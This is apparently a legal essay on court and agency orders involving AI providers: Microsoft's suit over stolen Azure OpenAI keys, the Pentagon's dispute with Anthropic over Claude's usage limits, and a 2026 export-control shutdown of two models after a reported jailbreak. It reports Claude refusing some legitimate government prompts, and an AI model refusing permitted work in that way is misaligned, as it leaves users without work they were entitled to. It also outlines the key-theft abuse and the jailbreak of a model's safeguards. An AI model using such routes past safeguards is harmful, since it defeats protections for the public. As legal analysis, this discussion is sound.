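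Another 2017 appeal, *U.S. v. Apple MacPro Computer*, gives little guidance on orders to third parties such as Apple, despite its title. The government was trying to make an individual decrypt his own seized devices, and a district court had held him in contempt for refusing. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Shoop v. Twyford* is more relevant because it requires a lawful use for whatever the order produces. Pym's order would probably have met that requirement, since a warrant already allowed the FBI to search Farook's phone.

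## The Azure OpenAI abuse case: orders to take online infrastructure offline

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen credentials to make images with OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, and asked a federal court to help it take the group's website offline. In the iPhone cases, the government wanted Apple to unlock iPhones, but here the company supplying the AI service was the one asking for help, and the third parties were the businesses that kept the website online. Courts have granted orders like this since at least 2010, usually with nobody arguing against them.

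### The suit and the seized website

The Azure OpenAI Service is Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. A customer's software identifies itself to the service with a secret code called an API key. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants stole customers' keys and used them to generate thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Some defendants allegedly built and ran the tools for doing this, and others used the tools to make the images.

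Microsoft filed the case, *Microsoft v. Does*, in the Eastern District of Virginia on December 19, 2024, against ten unidentified defendants, or "Does". In February 2025 it named four, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and still listed seven unidentified users as defendants. It dropped its claims against a resident of Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case. Microsoft sued under federal laws against computer hacking, bypassing copyright protections, misusing trademarks and racketeering, and under Virginia law.

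The court issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can grant before hearing from the defendants. It then issued a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts while the case continues. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the two orders let the company seize a website the group depended on. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company could redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators and start collecting evidence earlier than usual. The spokesperson added that Microsoft had secured the preservation of evidence at the places hosting parts of the operation.

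Microsoft's announcements do not name the outside companies that had to act, but the amended complaint narrows the possibilities. The website had a .net address. Verisign, the .net registry in Reston, Virginia, keeps the master list of those addresses, and registrars sell them to customers. Verisign or the registrar would have had to change the registration to give Microsoft the address. The complaint also mentions an Amazon server in Virginia and services from Cloudflare, which carries web traffic, so Amazon and Cloudflare probably held some of the evidence.

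Microsoft did not need a court order to change its own service. Its lawyer Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company had already revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

### Did the order rely on the Act?

It is unclear whether the Azure restraining order relied on the All Writs Act. The amended complaint does not cite the Act as a basis for jurisdiction, for its claims or for the relief it requests, but plaintiffs usually ask for emergency orders in a separate motion, which may have cited it. When Microsoft sued the operators of a phishing network in the same court in 2020, its motion cited the Act, the federal rule on injunctions and a trademark statute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction*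 (2020).

A case Google brought over a botnet, a network of infected devices that criminals control remotely, shows in more detail what the Act adds. In its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that unidentified defendants controlled more than ten million devices through the botnet, called BadBox 2.0. They used it for advertising fraud and sold other criminals access to the devices.

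The judge forbade the defendants, and anyone in active concert with them, to operate the botnet or use its domains. The order allowed Google only to request "best efforts" from hosting companies, but it commanded the registries, "pursuant to the All Writs Act", to unlock the listed domains and move them to a registrar of Google's choice. The registries had three business days, or as long as was practicable, to do this. They also had to prevent the defendants from transferring the domains or taking them back.

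The judge gave no reason in the order for treating hosts and registries differently. One possible reason is that Google wanted much more from the hosts. They would have had to block traffic, disable and preserve servers, find new addresses for innocent customers' content, and hand over records identifying the defendants. The registries mainly had to change entries in their own records. Not commanding the hosts to help would fit the Act's ban on unreasonable burdens, but the judge may simply have adopted Google's proposed wording.

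The judge did not apply the New York Telephone factors either. The findings cover the harm to Google, the strength of its claims, the hardship to each side and the public interest. Those are the usual tests for an injunction against a defendant, and none of them requires a judge to consider what a registry would have to do. The order is good evidence that courts use the Act against registries, but it is little guide to when they should.

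### Why judges usually agree

The registries would probably have lost under the New York Telephone factors anyway. A botnet's operators use their domains continuously, as the gamblers used their telephone lines, so the registry is close to the ongoing wrongdoing. The court also has few other ways to stop it. An injunction may have no effect on anonymous people abroad, but their website stops working if the registry disables its domain.

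Taking web addresses offline is routine work for the companies ordered to do it. In February 2010 a federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ordered Verisign to turn off more than 270 addresses connected to a botnet called Waledac, as reported in TheDomains' *Microsoft Gets Hundreds Of Domains Shut Down By A Federal Court* (2010). JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) reports that in 2021 the same court told registrars to put addresses that imitated those of real businesses on "client hold", a setting that stops an address from working. Registrars already have that setting, just as Mountain Bell already had its tracing program, so they don't have to design anything to comply.

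Judges grant these orders ex parte because warning the defendants would defeat the orders' purpose. *DNS Abuse*, an ICANN presentation on the Waledac operation, says that defendants who received notice could move the botnet and destroy evidence. It calls an order without notice "a very extraordinary remedy" and reports that the operation cut between 70,000 and 90,000 computers off from the botnet.

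A plaintiff can also strengthen its case by trying its own remedies first. In May 2026 a New York judge ordered the registrar GoDaddy and the host Cloudzy to prevent sellers of fraudulent software certificates, which make a program look trustworthy to Windows, from controlling a domain. According to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*, Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of the certificates in October 2025, but the sales continued, and the judge took this as support for the order. Microsoft's unsuccessful attempt is better evidence of necessity than the FBI offered in San Bernardino.

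The companies that receive these orders seldom have much reason to fight them. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023), written by a Microsoft manager and a lawyer who has represented the company in such cases, explains that American providers "have uniformly required a court order" before acting against criminal infrastructure. An order helps protect a host that is worried about breaking its contract with a customer.

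In 2021, Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti argued that courts lack the expertise to judge these requests and that companies obtain relief without properly litigating the merits. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey replied that judges examine sworn evidence and question witnesses, and that Microsoft tries hard to notify the defendants, who can appear at any time, and pursues the cases to a final judgment. But that is often a default judgment, which a court enters when the defendant never responds. If the registry does not object either, nobody argues about the limits of the Act, so the many successful cases, like the unopposed orders to unlock devices, are a weak guide to the law.

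### Whom an injunction can bind

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), an injunction binds only the parties to the case, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. Each must also have actual notice of the injunction. The rule stops a defendant from getting an accomplice to do what the court has forbidden. It also protects outsiders from punishment for disobeying an order they had no chance to contest.

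A registrar that knew about an injunction and helped the defendants move their website to a new address would probably be in active concert with them. A registry that only leaves an existing entry alone is harder to describe that way, since it is treating the defendants like any other customer. A ban on helping the defendants also does not clearly oblige anyone to transfer a domain to the plaintiff. Google's order dealt with both problems by adding a separate command to the registries under the Act.

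The objection is that Rule 65 already settles whom an injunction binds, leaving no gap for the Act to fill. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision about transporting prisoners, a court cannot use the Act to avoid a statute that specifically addresses the issue. Rule 65 is a court rule, but the Supreme Court adopted it under authority from Congress, and a judge could reasonably give it the same effect. If a plaintiff could reach any useful company just by also citing the Act, the rule would protect almost nobody.

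Supporters of these orders can rely on Justice White's 1977 opinion, which extended the Act to people who could frustrate a court's order merely by declining to act. That is broader than Rule 65(d)(2)'s "active concert or participation". On this view, the rule determines who must obey the injunction against the defendants, but it does not prevent the court from giving a registry a different order to keep that injunction from failing. White's opinion doesn't quite settle this, though, because the order to New York Telephone supported a search warrant and did not involve Rule 65.

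The supporters have the better argument when the registry only has to take away a domain the defendants may no longer use, because the court has already decided that question and the registry is carrying out the decision. Their argument is much weaker if the plaintiff wants the outside company to change its own conduct in a way the injunction against the defendants doesn't require. The plaintiff would then be seeking its main remedy from a company it hasn't sued, which Rule 65(d)(2) exists largely to prevent.

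Judges could reduce the problem by hearing from the third party first, as the Ninth Circuit required for telephone companies in the Mountain Bell case. The need for secrecy is a reason not to notify the defendants, but it rarely applies to Verisign. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey write that Microsoft speaks to infrastructure providers in advance, although in fast-moving cases a new provider may receive an order before any discussion.

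### A criminal's domain and a lawful product

Microsoft has usually had to post a bond of between $50,000 and $250,000 in these cases, as security in case the order is wrong. The critics called these amounts "absurdly low". Hogan-Burney and Ramsey consider them adequate, partly because the infrastructure is "being used only for cybercrime", and if that is true, the public loses nothing when it is switched off.

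It was not true in a 2014 case involving No-IP, a company that supplied web addresses to ordinary customers and criminals. A judge let Microsoft seize and redirect No-IP's domains without notice, and Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) condemned the decision. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey acknowledge that people who were not defendants briefly lost service. They attribute this to imperfect technical work, not to the order, and add that No-IP had seemed complicit with the criminals. A technical fault may well explain the outage, but it could affect innocent customers only because the order covered domains they shared with criminals.

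In the Google order, the court tried to reduce this danger by asking hosts to move unrelated content to new addresses and tell its owners. For a hosted AI model, the comparable precaution would be to suspend the wrongdoer's account and leave the model running.

Microsoft did much the same in the Azure case. The defendants had used their own website and OpenAI's models, which produced the images. Microsoft asked the court to take the website out of their control. It did not ask the court to switch off the models, and according to the complaint, cancelling and replacing the stolen keys ended their misuse. The complaint also accuses one defendant of using stolen keys to reach Google's AI services, but Microsoft did not seek an order shutting those down either.

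An injunction can forbid defendants to use both their own domain and someone else's AI model. Switching off the domain does little more than enforce that ban, but switching off the model would also cut off all its other users, whom the injunction does not restrict. The developer would lose a lawful business without any finding that it had done wrong, and a bond like the $75,000 one Google posted in the botnet case would cover little of that loss.

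## The Pentagon's demand for Claude without usage restrictions

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude models and told the company to drop its last two limits on military use. When Anthropic refused, the department threatened to compel it under a much stronger law than the All Writs Act, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for directing industry in the national defense. It then banned the company as a security risk instead.

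Nobody asked a court for an order under the All Writs Act, and the department had no warrant or judgment that such an order could support. The dispute is still relevant to the Act because it made lawyers consider what a developer would have to do, and changing a contract turned out to be very different from retraining a model.

### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human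 decision.

Judge Rita Lin found that these limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The department had not treated the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

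On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

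Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. But Trump gave agencies such as Hegseth's six months to phase out Claude, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful. Hegseth declared that the company would continue its services during that time. Neither post cited a law requiring the company to do so.

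### What the Defense Production Act allows

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzed the threat the day after Hegseth made it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in the article he gives the government's arguments a fair amount of credit. He thought Hegseth probably had in mind Title I of the act, which contains its main powers to compel.

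The mildest of these powers lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon would get the same Claude as other customers, only sooner. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody was disputing it.

Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds capable of performing them. He can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The government used these broader powers to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and two administrations used them to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have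 had little chance to define its limits.

President Biden had already used a different part of the statute to require AI developers to report on training and safety tests. That makes it harder for a developer to argue that the statute does not cover AI at all. It doesn't help the government much beyond that, because reporting on a product is a far lighter duty than supplying it on someone else's terms.

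A company that defies an order under the statute risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and go to court immediately if Hegseth carried out the threat. He also noted that the threat might succeed without an order, because other leading developers had reportedly accepted the department's terms.

The government's legal position would have been stronger than the FBI's was against Apple, because Congress granted a power to compel in the Defense Production Act and the argument is about how far that power extends. That grant also limits the All Writs Act, which cannot override a statute that already covers the matter. If a demand on a defense supplier went beyond what the Defense Production Act permits, the government would have trouble persuading a judge that the All Writs Act authorized it.

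### Changing the contract

The statute does not clearly require a company to make something it doesn't normally sell. Federal emergency and homeland security officials have interpreted it as requiring this, but Baker disagreed because he thought Congress would have had to state such a duty clearly. A Commerce Department regulation partly supports him, since it lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But the Commerce Department can remove that protection by directing otherwise.

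Rozenshtein also mentions the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress would hand an agency vast power in vague language. The doctrine has less force here than usual because Congress plainly wrote this statute to direct parts of the economy. It would matter more the further a demand went beyond priority access to an existing product.

Much therefore depends on whether Claude without the two restrictions is a new product. The government could argue that it is the same model with the same weights, provided on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein quotes another analyst, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither argument was "a slam dunk", but he suspects that the statute's broad language about conditions favors the government.

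Lin's later findings strengthen the government's argument. If the restrictions existed only on paper, dropping them would have left the software unchanged. Anthropic had also written special terms for the Pentagon before, which suggests that the terms are separable from the model. Anthropic would do better to defend the restrictions as terms of sale, because the same Commerce regulation lets a seller reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", again unless Commerce directs otherwise. A manufacturer that refuses to sell a part for loads it was never designed to bear can make a similar objection without claiming that the sale would require a different part.

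### Retraining the model

New contract terms might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted, because Claude can refuse a use that the contract permits. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of written principles and values and has disabled it from some tasks, such as making biological weapons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. If the Pentagon had won its "any lawful use" clause and Claude had then refused to choose targets, the Pentagon would next have demanded a model trained to do so.

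Such a demand looks much more like an order for a new product. Lin found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model the way it would update conventional software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. Priority over other customers would not help the Pentagon if the model it wanted did not exist.

The government could still argue that retraining is a service under the Defense Production Act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. It could add that Anthropic's business is training models and that the company had already made one specifically for national security customers. Prosecutors made a similar argument about Apple's programmers in 2016.

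Neither point quite answers Baker. A court could use a definition that includes development to decide what counts as a service, but the definition does not establish that a company must perform a service it doesn't offer. Claude Gov shows that Anthropic can adapt a model for the government, and the government would be right to rely on that if it wanted, say, better translation of intercepted messages. Claude Gov is less relevant to a model trained to do what Anthropic had decided Claude should not do.

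Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the iPhone cases and suggests that even with a proper statute, courts may refuse to make a company build something "fundamentally at odds with its own product". The comparison fits the San Bernardino order best, but no judge ruled on Apple's objections to that order. Rozenshtein quotes the Brooklyn decision, but Apple already had a way past the lock in that case, so the decision is weaker support for a rule against forcing companies to build something new than it first appears.

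### Are a model's safeguards speech?

Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment problem. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, makes the fullest version of this argument in an amicus brief, a filing by outsiders who want to inform the court. It submitted the brief in the California case with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others.

FIRE and its allies argue that Anthropic's developers, by choosing the data and writing the principles that Claude learns, determine what it will say, how it will analyze a question and when it will refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that online platforms can be exercising their own freedom of speech when they decide which posts to show. FIRE and its allies think training a model is a similar kind of editing. If so, the government cannot order a developer to remove safeguards, just as it cannot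 tell a newspaper what to print, and forcing Anthropic to make Claude express ideas the company rejects would be compelled speech. The Court has condemned compelled speech since 1943, when it stopped schools from making children salute the flag.

Frazier (2026), a commentator outside the case, makes a related argument in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warning that laws regulating the contents of documents like Claude's constitution would run into the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument fits AI better than it fitted Apple's unlocking software, because people read what Claude writes.

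The best reply is that much of what a model does is not expression. FIRE and its allies themselves describe a scenario in which Claude reads intelligence, picks targets, chooses weapons and launches strikes with no human involved. Launching a missile isn't speech, even if a language model does it, and a safeguard that prevents the launch is more like a gun's safety catch than an editorial. Courts had already distinguished between what ordinary code expresses and what it does. *Moody* may also protect less than Anthropic's supporters would like. Rozenshtein notes that several justices were skeptical about how far its protection for algorithms goes, and he considers the question of model training "genuinely unsettled".

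The brief also conflates the two restrictions in the contract with Claude's output, which Lin's findings treat separately. Removing the restrictions would not have changed Claude's output. A company's reasons for insisting on a contract term are certainly speech, but it's hard to see how Claude expresses the term itself.

A sensible court would probably look at the behavior the government wanted to change. Training Claude to praise a policy, or to stop criticizing one, would come very close to dictating an opinion, while training it to operate a drone would not. Surveillance falls in between, because a model that unmasks anonymous critics produces text, but the government wants that text for the names in it. Even full First Amendment protection would not guarantee that a developer won. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the case FIRE and its allies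 cite to show that national security does not relax the test.

### The designation in California

Hegseth used two procurement laws against Anthropic, not the Defense Production Act, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the D.C. Circuit case challenged a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, while the California case concerned a separate one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The California case also covered Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with the company.

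Lin blocked all three measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. She begins *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* by saying that the case "touches on an important public debate" about whether Claude is ready for such uses. Her injunction did not settle that debate. It restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the bans, and left the department free to stop using Claude and hire another developer by lawful means.

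On August 27 she issued a final ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for explaining its usage limits, and the reasons for them, in public and to the department. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that this speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

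The evidence of motive was unusually direct. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government insisted it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted Anthropic's usage limits for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also pointed to the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which showed that Hegseth had been prepared to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

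She also found that the government had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not fit § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She issued a permanent injunction and set the designation aside, as Gellis and Masnick reported in *supply chain risk*, a collection of Techdirt posts. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

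Lin's decision gives strong support to claims of retaliation but less to the theory that safeguards are speech. In a footnote, she declined to decide whether the government had discriminated against the content or viewpoint of Anthropic's speech. She did not need to, because punishing a company for criticizing the government is unlawful whether or not its software counts as speech.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His concern about reliability is reasonable, but it better supports choosing another supplier than forbidding a military contractor to use Claude for unrelated work.

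### The designation in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which reprinted the order, the judges thought the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk. In explaining the refusal, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained vital AI during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

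At the argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). This was a serious point because the statute allows a designation only when "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". But declining to buy Claude directly would not have removed it from the systems of the department's contractors. The department reconsidered the designation in June and kept it (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

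On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, citing Anthropic's influence over its own models. The company admitted that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it disapproves of, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model "would perform as needed and intended".

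Lin had found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department is running it. Katsas's reasoning does not depend on such access, because a developer can shape a model before delivery even if it has no control afterward. Whether the department could protect itself by testing is a harder question. Lin thought it important that the department tests each Claude model before approving it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On Katsas's account of encoded restrictions, almost any developer that trains its models to refuse requests could be a supply-chain risk. Anthropic differed from other developers because of its contract dispute, which the two courts interpreted differently. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

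The judges disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The wording cannot explain why the judges reached different results on free speech. Katsas concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting regulation of AI. Lin had considered and rejected that explanation, although she was also judging much wider bans than the one before Katsas.

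Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and the Clearinghouse's summary indicates that she disagreed with the majority about the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In mid-November, the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing, with no decision on the request.

Neither court decided whether the government can make a developer retrain a model. They were judging the government's power to stop using Claude and to make others stop. Katsas's ruling lets the department reject a supplier whose safeguards it dislikes, but doesn't make the supplier change them. If the government sought an order under the All Writs Act to have a model retrained, the developer could quote Hegseth's remark about having many other suppliers. The remark would make it harder for the government to explain, as it would have to under the Act, why it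 needed this developer's help.

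## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the AI Kill Switch bill

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but never did. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer within about five hours. The department relied on export-control law and did not go to court. That law regulates the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and the government had never before used it to take an AI model off the market. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order such shutdowns.

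### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.,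 and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10.

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He did not tell the company to switch anything off. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

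Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but the requirement took effect at once and the company said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It risked a penalty each time it served someone whose nationality it had not checked, so it cut everyone off. The threat of prosecution is enough to explain the complete shutdown. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that it may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since the shutdown extended the order's effects to American customers.

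### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the most detailed public defense of the government, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

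Anthropic thought the flaw was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known, and other available models could find them without a jailbreak. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before.

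Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending a system. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers had shown. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. Fable 5 had all of Mythos's hacking ability underneath its safeguards, and officials were apparently worried that the next jailbreak might unlock it. Anthropic could answer that this technique had exposed none of that ability, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of it. But it had acknowledged at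 the launch that somebody would probably find one. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much risk to accept from imperfect safeguards, and the government had published no standard for deciding that.

### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for certain "trusted partners" using Mythos 5, and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense only because Commerce could list the organizations that would use it.

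Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a type of filter, without retraining Fable 5. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned the next day.

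Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. It presented these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* adds that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed commitments to detect security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. The classifier dealt with the flaw that Amazon had found, but the promises about future models went well beyond fixing that flaw. Commerce was in a strong position to ask for these promises because the license requirement had no end date.

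### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose the requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without prior public notice or comment. Under the same regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

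For any of this to apply, Anthropic had to be exporting something. Rozenshtein considered what it could be.

The model weights fit the law best, because someone could copy them and take them abroad. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

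The model's output is another possibility. The law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any such items in the letter. Most of what people ask Fable 5 to write has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the government could justify blocking all of the model's output only by showing that the safeguards did not reliably hold back the dangerous part, which was the point in dispute.

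That leaves access to the running model, where the theory is weakest. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads that bill as a sign that Commerce needed more authority. One chamber's vote, like the stalled bills in the Brooklyn iPhone case, is weak evidence of what existing law means. The department's own opinions are better evidence because it had held that position for years.

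An agency can change its position, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so here. Reddie explains that a hosted model stays in the United States while its capabilities are available worldwide. A foreign intelligence service that can get the model to write attack code has little need for its own copy.

But that argument doesn't explain a ban on every foreigner. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, and Lutnick's requirement covered Canadians as well as Russians. The section on emerging technologies has no such limit, but it sets out an interagency and public notice process. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic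 would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Commerce would probably have struggled to defend the whole order in court.

### What review was available

Unlike a company ordered to assist under the All Writs Act, Anthropic had no judge to ask for relief unless it sued. It could also apply to Commerce for a license or negotiate with the department.

A suit would have been unusually difficult. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that people normally use to challenge a federal agency. The exemption covers the act's provisions on both judicial review and public notice. A court can still hear a claim that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but a claim that it exceeded its powers generally succeeds only if the violation is clear. Anthropic had a good argument that remote use is not an export, but persuading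 a court that the contrary view was plainly wrong would have been harder, because no court had ruled on the question for an AI model.

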